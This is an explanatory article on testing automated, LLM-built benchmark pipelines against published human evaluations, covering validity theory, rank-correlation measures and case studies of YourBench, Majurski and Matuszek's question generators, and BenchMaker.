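# Can automatically generated benchmark reports be trusted? Testing automated evaluations against published conclusions

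## What a reproduction check is and how agreement is measured

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and developers, researchers and governments use benchmarks to compare AI models. Until recently, people did most of the work of choosing what to test, writing or collecting the questions, running the models, marking the answers and writing up the findings. Language models can now do each of these jobs. An automated evaluation pipeline is software, usually built from language models, that does some or all of them. It produces a benchmark report containing scores, rankings and the conclusions drawn from them.

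A reproduction check gives the pipeline a question that people have already studied and tests whether it reaches the same conclusion. The earlier human-designed evaluation is called the reference study. This is one way to test an automatically generated report when it can't be compared with the truth, since there is no record of how much medical knowledge or bias each model actually has. For example, researchers have had software rewrite parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects, and checked whether the models still ranked in the same order. The value of a match depends a good deal on what matched and on whether the reference study was sound.

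### Where errors enter a pipeline

An evaluation has five stages: defining the construct (the ability or tendency the test should measure), writing tasks, running models, grading and reporting.

Errors in defining what to test are the hardest to spot afterwards, because each question may be fine on its own. "Medical knowledge" can mean recall of textbook facts or the ability to advise a patient who describes symptoms badly. A pipeline that starts from the label alone will test one of these without anyone having chosen which.

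Faults in the tasks are easier to count. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, a 2025 paper on a question-writing system named BenchMaker, reports a manual check of 80 machine-written questions. The check found three questions with a wrong answer marked as correct and three with no correct option, an error rate of 7.5%.

Small choices in how the models are run can affect the results, such as the wording of the prompt, the answer format, and whether the prompt includes worked examples. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) re-ran 14 benchmarks that HELM, a large earlier evaluation project, had already run. On ten of them, their model rankings correlated with HELM's at 0.74 on average. On the other four, where a model had to type an answer that matched a label exactly, the average was 0.25. They attribute the difference to formatting, because HELM had shown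 the models examples and they had not. Each correlation rests on only the three models that appear in both datasets, but the gap is large. In *Lifting the benchmark iceberg with item-response theory*, Schilling-Wilhelmi, Alampara and Jablonka likewise trace much of the variability in model rankings to implementation choices that are not visible in published scores.

An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools and turns its output into actions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 agent benchmarks and found that they rank fixed combinations of model and scaffold with a reliability of 0.935 to 0.994, on a scale that ends at 1. When the benchmarks are used to rank the underlying models, reliability ranges from 0.148 to 0.841, depending on the benchmark. A report that credits the model with what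 the scaffold did makes an error at this stage, however good its questions are.

Grading is often done by an LLM judge, a language model that marks other models' answers, and these judges also make mistakes. When BenchMaker's judge checked the same 80 questions for faults, it flagged five, only three of which were among the six that people had found. Even when the results are sound, a report can misrepresent them by calling a one-point lead a win or by describing a test of school arithmetic as a test of reasoning.

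A reproduction check does not reveal all of these errors. If 7.5% of the questions have a wrong answer in the key, every model loses points, and strong models lose somewhat more than weak ones. The gaps between models shrink, but their order usually stays the same, so comparing rankings would not reveal the problem. An error that favours particular models, such as a judge model giving higher scores to writing in its own style, can change the order even if every question is sound.

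### Three activities that share a name

"Reproducing a result" can mean at least three things. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) reserves "reproducibility" for obtaining consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis. Researchers in many fields expect this to give near-identical numbers. Evaluations of language models are expected to match less closely, because the models produce text partly at random. Buran and Čadek observe in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated runs of one evaluation often vary more than simple sampling error predicts, especially with agents.

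In the same report, "replicability" means consistent results across studies of the same question, each with its own data. For a benchmark, a team would write new questions using the original method and test models on them. The National Academies add that the outcome may not be a simple pass or fail, and that it is often better to ask to what degree one result replicates another.

*Read the Paper, Write the Code*, by Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, adopts a finer scheme that splits reproducibility itself into three kinds of check, all on the original data: re-running the original code, rebuilding the analysis from the paper's description, and trying reasonable alternative analyses.

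A reproduction check of a pipeline fits none of these definitions well, because it uses new questions, usually a new grader, and often new models. More importantly, a failed reproduction check makes people doubt the new pipeline, whereas a failed ordinary replication makes them doubt the old finding. They doubt the pipeline because they have taken the old finding as settled, which is reasonable only to the extent that the finding is well supported. The shared vocabulary can also mislead, since a developer may call a pipeline "reproducible" because it gives the same numbers twice, even though a pipeline that measures the wrong thing can do the same.

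### What has to match

Some published conclusions are harder to match than others because they make stronger claims. The weakest claims give only the direction of a difference, such as that model A does better than model B, which a random guess would get right half the time. A ranking combines these directions for every pair of models. Stronger claims give the size of a difference (A leads B by ten points) or, stronger still, the absolute scores (A gets 80%, B gets 70%). The strongest claims are explanations, for instance that A leads because of its greater knowledge of pharmacology and not because it follows the answer format better.

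If a reproduction matches every published score exactly, it also matches the gaps between models and their ranking. In practice, scores only have to match within a tolerance, so a pipeline that lands within two points of every published score can still reverse two models that were one point apart. Conversely, a benchmark can keep the models in order while shifting or compressing all their scores, as Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *EVALBUILDER*, a framework for testing whether AI agents can build cheap substitutes for expensive benchmarks.

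Kohler and colleagues had AI agents redo the statistical analyses of 48 social-science papers from a description of the methods and the original data. For the three best agents, the recomputed coefficient had the same sign as the published one over 85% of the time and fell within the published 95% confidence interval over 70% of the time. Reporting only the weaker conclusion, that the signs matched, would have made the agents look noticeably better.

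Agreement between scores cannot establish what explains them. The bias benchmark BBQ has questions like "John and Maria often go to the gym together; who is strong?" The passage does not say, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype or reasoning badly. Two evaluations could therefore find the same BBQ accuracy while one report attributes the errors to bias and the other to poor reasoning. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy ranks models more as reasoning benchmarks do than as other bias benchmarks do, which is some evidence for poor reasoning. The correlation with reasoning benchmarks is stronger by 0.15 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.23.

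### Reliability, validity and the two classic papers

Reliability is how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree. Validity is how well the evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of what it is said to measure. Both terms, and most of the arguments about them, come from psychological testing.

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) treats reliability and validity as two ends of a continuum. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts whose methods are as different as possible. Reproduction checks also fall along this continuum. A pipeline that imitates the reference questions, keeps their format and uses the same judge is near the reliability end, even if it words the questions differently. A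 pipeline that measures the same construct with another kind of task is nearer the validity end, so a match there is stronger evidence of validity.

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance", and the definition also works for models. The paper addresses a problem that reproduction checks share: no available yardstick is fully trustworthy, so the yardstick may be no more valid than the test. In its example, investigators check a test of rigidity against psychiatrists' ratings, which are themselves based on scraps of behaviour such as whether a patient straightens the desk blotter. If two tests that ought to agree do not, the correlation alone cannot show whether the fault lies in the first test, the second, or the idea that both measure the same thing. Similarly,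 when a reproduction check fails, the fault may lie in the pipeline, the reference study or the construct.

They also described how a test can become more reliable than the standard first used to check it. People first took mercury thermometers seriously because the readings roughly agreed with how hot things felt, but today nobody would correct a thermometer by touch. Further support came from observers agreeing on the readings, from melting points that were nearly constant from sample to sample, and eventually from a theory that explained why mercury expands with heat. A pipeline might in principle also end up better than the human study it began by imitating, but it would need independent support of that kind.

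Such support can come from checking whether a test separates groups that should differ, which is now often called a known-groups check. Cronbach and Meehl cite a scale of attitudes toward the church on which churchgoers and non-churchgoers scored differently. No difference would have been strong evidence against the scale. They did not want a perfect split either, since some people attend church without enthusiasm.

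Correlations between tests give two further kinds of evidence. Convergent evidence is agreement with other measures of the same construct. Discriminant evidence is the lack of agreement with measures of other constructs, and people forget it more often. Campbell and Fiske insisted on both, because a test can fail by correlating too highly with tests it was meant to differ from. They reprinted data from 1934 in which schoolchildren rated one another on several traits and also took a word-association test for the same traits. In these data, the method affected the correlations far more than the trait did. Peer ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with peer ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with word-association scores for courtesy.

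Campbell and Fiske's remedy was to measure several traits by several methods and put all the correlations in one table. Two measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate more strongly than measures that share neither trait nor method. Ideally, they should also correlate more strongly than measures of different traits that share a method. In their view, most psychological tests of the day failed this last comparison.

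AI benchmarks are not clearly better. Desai and colleagues adapted the approach to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Model rankings often correlated as strongly between knowledge and reasoning benchmarks as within each group. A shared score format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When the researchers classified format only by whether an LLM judge did the scoring, its coefficient rose to 0.526 and the effect of a shared subject disappeared. They did not control for general model ability, which probably explains part of the overlap between knowledge and reasoning. Still, if the pipeline and the reference study in a reproduction check both use an LLM judge, some of their agreement may come from the judging.

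Some checks succeeded. Benchmarks for refusal (declining harmful requests) and over-refusal (declining harmless ones) came out strongly opposed, as their designers intended.

### The formulas, with an example

Each of n models has a score rᵢ from the reference study and a score sᵢ from the pipeline. The usual measures of rank agreement depend only on the order of the scores.

Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to ranks. If no models tie, it simplifies to

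ρ = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of model i. Kendall's tau works with pairs of models. Let C be the number of pairs that both evaluations put in the same order and D the number they put in opposite orders. With no ties,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Both run from −1 (the order reversed) to 1 (the same order). Pairwise accuracy is simply the share of pairs in the right order:

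pairwise accuracy = C / (number of pairs that the reference separates)

Zhu and colleagues use this measure, leaving out pairs that tie in the reference and counting a tie in the new benchmark as a mistake. Without ties, τ = 2 × pairwise accuracy − 1, so a tau of 0.8 and a pairwise accuracy of 0.9 are the same result. A paper that reports pairwise accuracy can therefore seem to show closer agreement than one that reports tau.

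For absolute scores the common measure is mean absolute error:

MAE = (1/n) Σ|sᵢ − rᵢ|

Without the absolute-value bars, this gives the bias, which is positive when the pipeline scores models too high on average and negative when it scores them too low.

Suppose a reference study gives five models, A to E, the scores 80, 61, 60, 50 and 40, and a pipeline gives the same scores but swaps those of B and C. Two models each move by one rank, so Σdᵢ² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Nine of the ten pairs keep their order and one is reversed, so τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8 and pairwise accuracy is 0.9. B and C are each off by one point, so the mean absolute error across the five models is 0.4 points. The table adds two other possible pipeline errors.

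| Result from the pipeline | Rho | Tau | Pairwise accuracy | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C trade scores | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 points |
| Every score is 15 points too low | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 15 points |
| A and E trade scores | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 16 points |

The pipeline that gets every score badly wrong agrees better on rank than the one that is off by a single point on two models. Which pipeline is better depends on the conclusion being checked. Someone choosing between A and B needs the correct order, but deciding whether a model clears a fixed safety threshold requires an accurate score.

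A pipeline can also match the reference ranking by luck. There are n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 possible orders of n models, and only one is the reference ranking, so a pipeline that shuffled the models at random would match it exactly with probability 1/n!. That is 1 in 6 for three models, 1 in 24 for four, 1 in 120 for five and about 1 in 3.6 million for ten. A near miss is more likely. With five models, four orders differ from the reference by one swap of neighbours, so counting the exact match, a random shuffle reaches a tau of 0.8 or better 5 times in 120, or 1 in 24. A perfect score means little with three models, where rho can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1.

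The random shuffle is still too weak a baseline. Some models are better than others at nearly everything, so almost any sensible test will rank a large recent model above a small old one. A pipeline that wrote history questions instead of chemistry questions might well recover the chemistry ranking. A fairer baseline is how closely the same models' ranking on a test of something else would match the published ranking.

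### How measured agreement depends on the set-up

That baseline can be high. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, collected published scores for more than 40 benchmarks and 200 models. Across 20 randomly sampled models, MMLU and Chatbot Arena had a Kendall's tau of 0.76. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, while Chatbot Arena ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. The data end in January 2024, so the models are long out of date, but the paper remains a standard source on how much agreement scores depend on choices that researchers often make without comment.

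One choice is which reference to compare a benchmark with. AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction-following, had a tau of 0.82 with Chatbot Arena and 0.57 with MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations. Both were plausible references, so a developer who reported only one could have made AlpacaEval 2 look either well confirmed or mediocre.

The choice of models matters at least as much. With only a handful of models, the standard deviation of tau across random subsets approached 0.25. For Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, tau ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the models included. Agreement was lower for models adjacent in the ranking than for models picked at random from the whole range, and the top three, which most readers care about, almost never matched across benchmarks. Because a wider spread of ability raises agreement, a pipeline's developers can unintentionally raise their agreement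 figure by including a few very weak models.

The choice of metric also affects how much agreement is measured. Pearson's correlation, which uses scores instead of ranks, came out about 0.2 higher than Kendall's tau on the same data. Perlitz and colleagues fitted a line relating the two, on which a tau of 0.7 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.81. Yet earlier papers had used cut-offs of 0.7 or 0.8 for "high" agreement, and one applied 0.8 to both rank and score correlations.

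They recommend testing at least ten models, drawn at random from the full range, against a reference that averages the models' win rates over several benchmarks. Instead of using a fixed cut-off, they would compare a benchmark's agreement with the reference to that of other benchmarks, and accept it if it falls no more than one standard deviation below their average. Under common practice, the standard deviation of the measured agreement was 0.31. It fell to 0.23 with the combined reference alone, 0.23 with the comparison to other benchmarks alone, and 0.20 with the better choice of models alone. With all three changes, it fell to 0.10. *Benchmark^2* (2026), a framework for grading benchmarks, still uses fixed cut-offs, calling an average tau above 0.7 high and one below 0.4 low.

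Perlitz and colleagues warn that high agreement between two benchmarks does not show that they measure the same quality, because strong models are strong at many tasks. Low agreement is ambiguous because the new benchmark may measure something else, or one of the two may be so noisy that its own results would not agree across two runs.

Benchmark scores can be very noisy. Hardy and colleagues use a reliability coefficient equal to the squared correlation between the scores an evaluation gives and the scores it would give if averaged over all the conditions that should not matter. The coefficient was 0.148 for the agent benchmark that ranked underlying models least reliably. Even a pipeline that knew each model's true standing would therefore correlate with that benchmark at only about 0.38, the square root of 0.148, and would fail any reproduction check based on it. Hardy and colleagues estimate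 that even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by only 0.097 at most, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from having tried so few scaffolds.

### How often benchmarks justify their own validity

The quality of the reference study therefore matters, but published benchmarks often come with little information about it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) started from 46,114 papers at leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. Keyword searches, a first screening by a language model and a manual check left 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for language models, which 29 experts then reviewed using a common questionnaire.

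Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Just over a third (35.2%) compared their benchmark with others for similar abilities, which is needed for convergent evidence. Most papers (78.2%) defined the ability in question, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested. These figures depend on judgment, and when two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement was moderate (0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also excludes benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, which might look better or worse.

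Official guidance is also at an early stage. NIST, the US standards agency, took comments on a draft about automated benchmark evaluations until March 2026. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices for validity and reproducibility as "only beginning to emerge".

A pipeline that matches one of the other 46.6% has matched a number whose meaning its creators did not defend. If the reference contains errors, a faithful match may reproduce them too. The most relevant figure for reproduction checks is probably that only 16.0% of the papers Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. If the reference study gives no error bars and a pipeline swaps the models that the study ranked second and third, nobody can tell from the published scores whether the pipeline was wrong or the original order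 was due to chance.

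## YourBench: regenerating parts of the MMLU knowledge test

YourBench is software that turns a user's documents into a test for language models. *Yourbench* (Shashidhar, Fourrier and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a way to get fresh benchmarks without human annotation. The developers, from the AI company Hugging Face and the University of Illinois, released the first version in April 2025. To show that it works, they rebuilt seven of MMLU's 57 subjects and compared eight models' scores on the old and new questions.

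YourBench's main result was a perfect match between the two rankings, with a Spearman's rho of 1.00. Its appendix also reports a rho of 0.30, calculated from the same scores without averaging them. The paper gives every score with its standard error, so anyone can work out where the two figures come from.

### How the pipeline writes questions

YourBench splits each document into chunks, and a language model summarises the whole document. A generator model then writes questions and answers from a chunk, with the summary as context. For questions that need facts from more than one place, it gets several chunks.

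YourBench can use several models to generate questions from the same documents, which matters because the models write different kinds of question. In the developers' comparison, OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest share of valid questions but the least variety. Qwen2.5 32B had the most variety, and 81% of its questions were valid. DeepSeek V3 was close to the best on both measures, with 90% of its questions valid.

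The generator must support each answer with citations, which are passages copied from the source. YourBench checks these by string matching. For each citation it finds the most similar stretch of the source and computes

similarity = 2M / (|c| + |s|)

where |c| and |s| are the lengths of the citation and the stretch of source, and M is the length of the best block of text they share. An exact copy scores 1. A 100-character citation that shares an 80-character block with a 100-character stretch scores 0.8. YourBench averages the scores of an answer's citations and drops the question if the average is below 0.85. It then removes near-duplicates, so that one fact doesn't count many times over.

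String matching catches invented quotations, but it doesn't check whether the answer follows from a real one. Suppose a passage says that a treaty adopted in 1961 took effect in 1964. A question that asks when the treaty took effect and marks 1961 as correct would pass as long as the citation was accurate. *SHELF* (2026), a machine-written benchmark for bibliographic tasks, raises the related concern that although YourBench makes it cheap to refresh a test, the meaning of the test's labels still depends on the generator.

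The developers also had three annotators rate each question in a sample, and by majority vote about 85% were valid. The annotators' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A valid question had to be clear, sensible and answerable from the passage and summary alone. These criteria don't cover whether the answer in the key is right, so the key's error rate could be higher or lower than 15%. The 85% is also an average over all the generators and question types, so the share may differ for the MMLU questions.

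### The MMLU check

For each subject, the developers gave YourBench a few relevant Wikipedia pages and had it write multiple-choice questions in the style of MMLU. According to their project page, *YourBench*, this took less than five minutes and under $2 per subject, and less than $15 in total. They then ran eight models from 2023 and 2024, all from the Llama and Qwen families, on both sets of questions. These are the models' average scores over the seven subjects, in percent:

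| Model | Original MMLU questions | YourBench questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84.8 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.4 | 69.9 |
| Qwen1 72B | 80.3 | 69.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.6 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 66.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 72.4 | 66.2 |
| Qwen1 7B | 62.0 | 59.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.0 | 42.8 |

The order is the same in both columns. The developers' main text mentions seven data points, but there are eight models, which has left some doubt about what they averaged. Averaging each model's scores in the appendix over the seven subjects gives eight points, with a rho of 1.00 and a Pearson correlation of 0.9646, exactly as published. Averaging over the models instead would give seven points, one per subject, but their Pearson correlation is about −0.09, so "seven" is evidently a slip.

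In another slip, the appendix's column of averages doesn't always match the subject scores beside it. For example, it gives Qwen2.5 7B an average of 70.78 on the new questions, but the seven scores average 69.35. Using that column would put Qwen2.5 7B second on the new questions and fourth on the old ones, and rho would be 0.93. The averages in the table above come from the subject scores.

### Why averaging raised the agreement

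Across the 56 unaveraged points, one for each model in each subject, rho was 0.30 and the Pearson correlation was 0.38. The developers suggest that variation between subjects or noise in single measurements may explain these low correlations. Averaging reduces both, but they have different consequences for a user.

Noise is the more familiar of the two. Suppose one model is truly 4 points better than another in every subject, and the measured gap in each subject varies by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points. A test in one subject puts the better model ahead about 79% of the time. Over seven subjects, the standard deviation of the average gap falls to 5/√7, or about 1.9 points, and the better model is ahead about 98% of the time. Adding questions also reduces noise. In *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), a study of how far benchmarks can shrink, a random 5% of the questions in TruthfulQA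 gave an average rho of 0.93, and 20% gave 0.98.

Shifts in difficulty can lower the correlation even when there is no noise at all. Take two models, X and Y, and two subjects:

| Model | History, original | Chemistry, original | History, new | Chemistry, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| Y | 70 | 50 | 40 | 60 |

X leads Y by ten points in each subject on both tests, so the ranking is the same. But the new history questions are harder than the old ones and the new chemistry questions are easier, so the correlation across the four pairs of scores is −0.6. Averaging over subjects removes this problem, because a shift in difficulty moves both models' averages by the same amount.

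The YourBench data look much more like this second example. In social science, the eight models averaged 83% on the original questions and 48% on the new ones. In virology, their average rose from 51% to 58%. Within each subject, though, the models stayed in roughly the same order. Rho ranged from 0.81 in astronomy to 0.98 in international law, with an average of 0.91. The low figure of 0.30 therefore comes mostly from changes in the relative difficulty of the subjects, rather than from YourBench ranking models badly within a subject.

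It does rule out using the scores to find a model's strong and weak subjects. Social science was Llama 3 70B's best subject on the original questions, at 92%, but its worst on the new ones, at 50.5%. Someone using YourBench to decide where that model needed improvement would have chosen its strongest subject on MMLU.

The rho of 1.00 means only that these eight models, averaged over these seven subjects, rank in the same order on both tests. The within-subject figures are a better guide for choosing a model for work in one subject. They suggest that the broad order will hold, but closely ranked models may swap places.

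### How surprising is a perfect match?

On the original questions, Llama 2 7B was 12 points behind the next model, and Qwen1 7B was 10 points behind the one above it. Almost any knowledge test would put these two last. With their places fixed, a random shuffle would put the other six models in the right order 1 time in 720. That is a better baseline than the 1 in 40,320 chance of ordering all eight correctly, which is too easy to beat.

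Of those six models, the second to fourth scored within 0.6 points of one another on the new questions, and the fifth and sixth were 0.4 points apart. The published standard errors imply that each average is uncertain by about one point, but the gaps may be less uncertain because all the models answered the same questions. A test that placed these two groups correctly but ordered the models within them at random would match perfectly 1 time in 12 (1/(3! × 2!)).

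A small change in the astronomy scores would have broken the match. The scores are all multiples of 1/71, so the new set evidently had 71 questions. If Llama 3 70B had got two more of them wrong, it would have dropped from second place to third and rho would have fallen to 0.98, still excellent agreement but a less striking result.

If the new questions measure knowledge of their subject, they should rank models more like the original questions in that subject than like those in other subjects. YourBench does not report this harder test, but its scores show almost no difference: across all seven subjects, the average rho between new and original questions is 0.91 when the subjects match and 0.90 when they don't. The new astronomy questions match the original virology ranking (rho 0.93) better than the original astronomy ranking (0.81), and the new international law questions reproduce the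 original astronomy ranking exactly.

Campbell and Fiske wanted this kind of discriminant evidence, and it is missing here. The ranking seems to come almost entirely from general ability, so recovering it is very weak evidence that YourBench captured the subject matter. Eight models with such different abilities are a poor sample for finding subject-specific strengths, and a real effect could be too small to see, but the same limitation applies to the headline figure.

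Average scores can also correlate highly between benchmarks that test different things. *SimBench* (2025) tests how well language models simulate human behaviour, yet its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.94 with those on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The correlation between YourBench and MMLU was 0.96. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is rough, but it gives some idea of how high a correlation must be before it is convincing evidence that two benchmarks test the same thing.

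### Harder questions or faulty ones

Every model's average was lower on the new questions. The mean drop was 8.4 points, but it was 2 points for Qwen1 7B and almost 14 for Llama 3 70B. The absolute scores therefore didn't match the original ones, and the drops varied too much for a single correction to fix this. An organisation that required 75% on MMLU before using a model would have accepted four of the eight models on the original questions and none on the new ones.

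The developers describe the new questions as consistently more challenging, which holds for the models' average scores but not for every subject. Scores fell in social science (by 36 points), world religions (28), astronomy (9) and international law (2), and rose in anatomy (8), virology (6) and nutrition (2). Scores may have fallen because the models had seen the original MMLU questions in training, which would have inflated their old scores. Memorisation alone would not explain why scores rose in three subjects, or why they fell so much more in social science and world religions than in the others.

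The results for social science and world religions are somewhat suspect. On the new social science questions, seven of the eight models scored between 46% and 52%, although their original scores ranged from 80% to 92%. The scores could be this close because many questions are too hard for all the models, or because many have wrong answer keys or make sense only to someone with the Wikipedia page open. If a large share of the questions are faulty in this way, even strong models can't score near 100%, so their scores bunch together below that limit. The scores alone can't show which explanation is right, so someone would have to check the questions that the best models got wrong against the source.

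The perfect ranking would not help anyone find such faults, because nearly all the models lost a similar amount in social science and that subject had little effect on the overall order.

### Later checks

Shashidhar and colleagues, who developed YourBench, have since run a larger check themselves, reported in the 2025 Conference on Language Modeling version of their paper. They reproduced MMLU-Pro with new questions and tested 86 models, for under $15 per model. The Pearson correlations were between 0.91 and 0.99, and with 86 models, luck is no longer a serious explanation. However, the models range from 400 million to 405 billion parameters, and Perlitz and colleagues found that a wide spread raises the correlation. Even with a correlation of 0.95, the two tests could give different rankings of the few models a buyer is choosing between.

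Hugging Face's YourBench page offers some question sets, labelled as reproductions, that OpenAI's o4-mini generated. Outsiders can inspect the questions or run newer models on them. The sets include about 1,830 entries for biology and 805 for chemistry.

No independent group seems to have repeated the seven-subject check with later models. The closest work, *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2025), compares machine-written questions from a different pipeline with the human-written ones in twelve question-answering datasets and reports a rho of 0.91 on the models' average scores. The newest models in the original check came out in 2024. Strong models now score close to the maximum on MMLU, where a few faulty MMLU questions can decide their order. Repeating the check with these models would be a harder test of YourBench,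 but the MMLU ranking would be a less reliable standard.

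## Machine-written versions of human test sets: rankings and difficulty

YourBench rebuilt one exam, and its perfect match with the original seems to have come mostly from the models' general ability. Other studies have compared machine-written tests with a wider range of human ones, and some also varied the model that wrote the questions or measured how hard the new questions were. The machine-written tests usually ranked models in close to the same order as the human tests. However, agreement depended heavily on which model wrote the questions, and the new tests were often easier than the ones they imitated.

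### New questions for old passages

Majurski and Matuszek used twelve datasets in which each human-written question comes with a passage that contains the answer. The passages include Wikipedia paragraphs, biomedical abstracts and parts of a computer security textbook. They had models write new questions from 100 passages in each dataset, then compared scores on the new questions with scores on the human-written ones.

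The generator model first lists topics in the passage that would make difficult exam questions. Then, one topic at a time, it writes a question, the correct answer and a justification. The justification is not used in the test, but writing it should make the generator less likely to give a wrong answer. For multiple-choice tests, the model also writes the wrong options. For example, from a paragraph about France's campaigns of 1756 and 1757, Llama 3.3 70B asked when French ships defended the fortress of Louisbourg and gave the years 1755 to 1758 as options.

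Most of the human questions needed changes first. For example, "What day was the game played on?" makes sense only next to a passage about Super Bowl 50. Another model, Llama 4 Maverick, rewrote such questions to stand alone and added three wrong options to each. The content of the reference questions therefore came mostly from people, but the wording and the wrong answers came from a model. This may have raised the agreement somewhat. The results were almost the same when two other models did the rewriting, so at least the choice of rewriter mattered little.

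Thirteen models answered both sets. When the researchers pooled the multiple-choice questions from five generators, the rank correlation (Spearman) with the human questions was 0.91 and the score correlation (Pearson) was 0.74. The rank correlation compares each model's average over all the datasets, while the score correlation uses each model's score on each dataset separately. Averaging can raise a correlation considerably, as YourBench's results showed. So the 0.91 is the relevant figure for choosing the best model overall, while the 0.74 is more relevant to predicting a model's score on one kind of material. With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.91 runs from roughly 0.7 to 0.97.

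The same five generators did much worse with open-ended questions, which an LLM judge graded, and the rank correlation fell to 0.61. This drop is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that none of its findings change with the question format.

In a case study in the same paper, Majurski and Matuszek generated one test from an article about robotic prosthetic hands and another from an article about AI benchmarks. The two tests' rankings of the models had a correlation of 0.91 in multiple-choice form and 0.97 in open-ended form. They agreed as closely as the rankings from machine-written and human questions about the same passages, even though the two articles covered unrelated subjects. Majurski and Matuszek attribute the agreement between the two articles to overall model capability, which could also explain most of the agreement between machine-written and human questions.

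They also rebuilt six subjects of MMLU-Pro from open textbooks, without access to the material behind the original questions. Between the rebuilt and original versions, the score correlation was 0.78 and the rank correlation 0.83, which is fairly good given that the topics didn't line up. In a manual check, 111 of 120 questions were sound and had correct answers. Some of the other nine asked what "the text" mentioned, although the models taking the test never saw it.

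### Changing the generator model

Each of the 13 models also served as a generator on its own. The prompts and passages stayed the same, so the results show how much depends on the model inside the pipeline. These are some of the correlations with the human questions:

| Generator model | Scores, multiple choice | Ranks, multiple choice | Ranks, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
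| Five generators pooled | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| o4-mini | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| phi-4 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.46 |

If a company validated this pipeline with Llama 4 Maverick and later switched to gpt-4.1-mini to save money, the score correlation would fall from 0.82 to 0.28, even though the code and documents had not changed. The original validation applied to the pipeline with Maverick, so a report that cited it after the switch would be misleading.

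gpt-4.1-mini wrote questions so easy that nearly every model scored close to 100%. The questions were also very long, and Majurski and Matuszek suspect that the added detail steers a model toward the answer. The Louisbourg question, from another generator, is a mild example because it repeats almost the whole sentence from the passage and leaves out only the year. The rank correlation for gpt-4.1-mini was still 0.75, so a developer who checked only rankings would have noticed some loss of agreement but could easily have missed how little the scores varied.

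It would have been hard to predict which generators would do well. gpt-4.1 reached only 0.58 on scores, even though an LLM judge rated its questions highly for clarity, correctness and grounding in the passage. On multiple choice, the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B matched the human ranking better than gpt-4.1 did. The best generator also depended on the format. Maverick had the highest rank correlation for multiple choice, but Gemma 3 27B was well ahead of it on open-ended questions.

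Pooling several generators gives some protection against a bad one, though the pool of five did slightly worse than Maverick alone. Nobody could have known in advance that Maverick would come first, so the pool's result is probably a fairer estimate of what a new user would get. The researchers recommend checking any new set of generators against their twelve datasets. This is cheap, since an average run with gpt-4.1, the most expensive model they used, cost $16.

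### The closest match so far

BenchMaker, the system described in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, has the best agreement figures of the systems compared here. It needs only a short description of what the test should cover, without source documents or human-written questions. The generator checks its work at each step of writing a question and starts again if it finds an error. It then answers the finished question several times. If its most common answer differs from the answer key, it compares the reasoning behind both answers and keeps the one it rates as more convincing.

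The developers tested 21 models on BenchMaker's questions and on four human-made benchmarks. The Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.969 for MMLU-Pro, 0.946 for HellaSwag (commonsense reasoning), 0.931 for MATH (competition mathematics) and 0.972 for WritingBench (creative writing). The average rank correlation was 0.967.

Simply asking GPT-4o mini to write the questions achieved much of this agreement, with correlations of 0.867 for MMLU-Pro and 0.844 for HellaSwag. The more elaborate procedure made the most difference in mathematics, where the simple request gave a correlation of only 0.654. Using more questions also helped. For MMLU-Pro, the correlation rose from 0.898 with 125 questions per topic description to 0.969 with 500.

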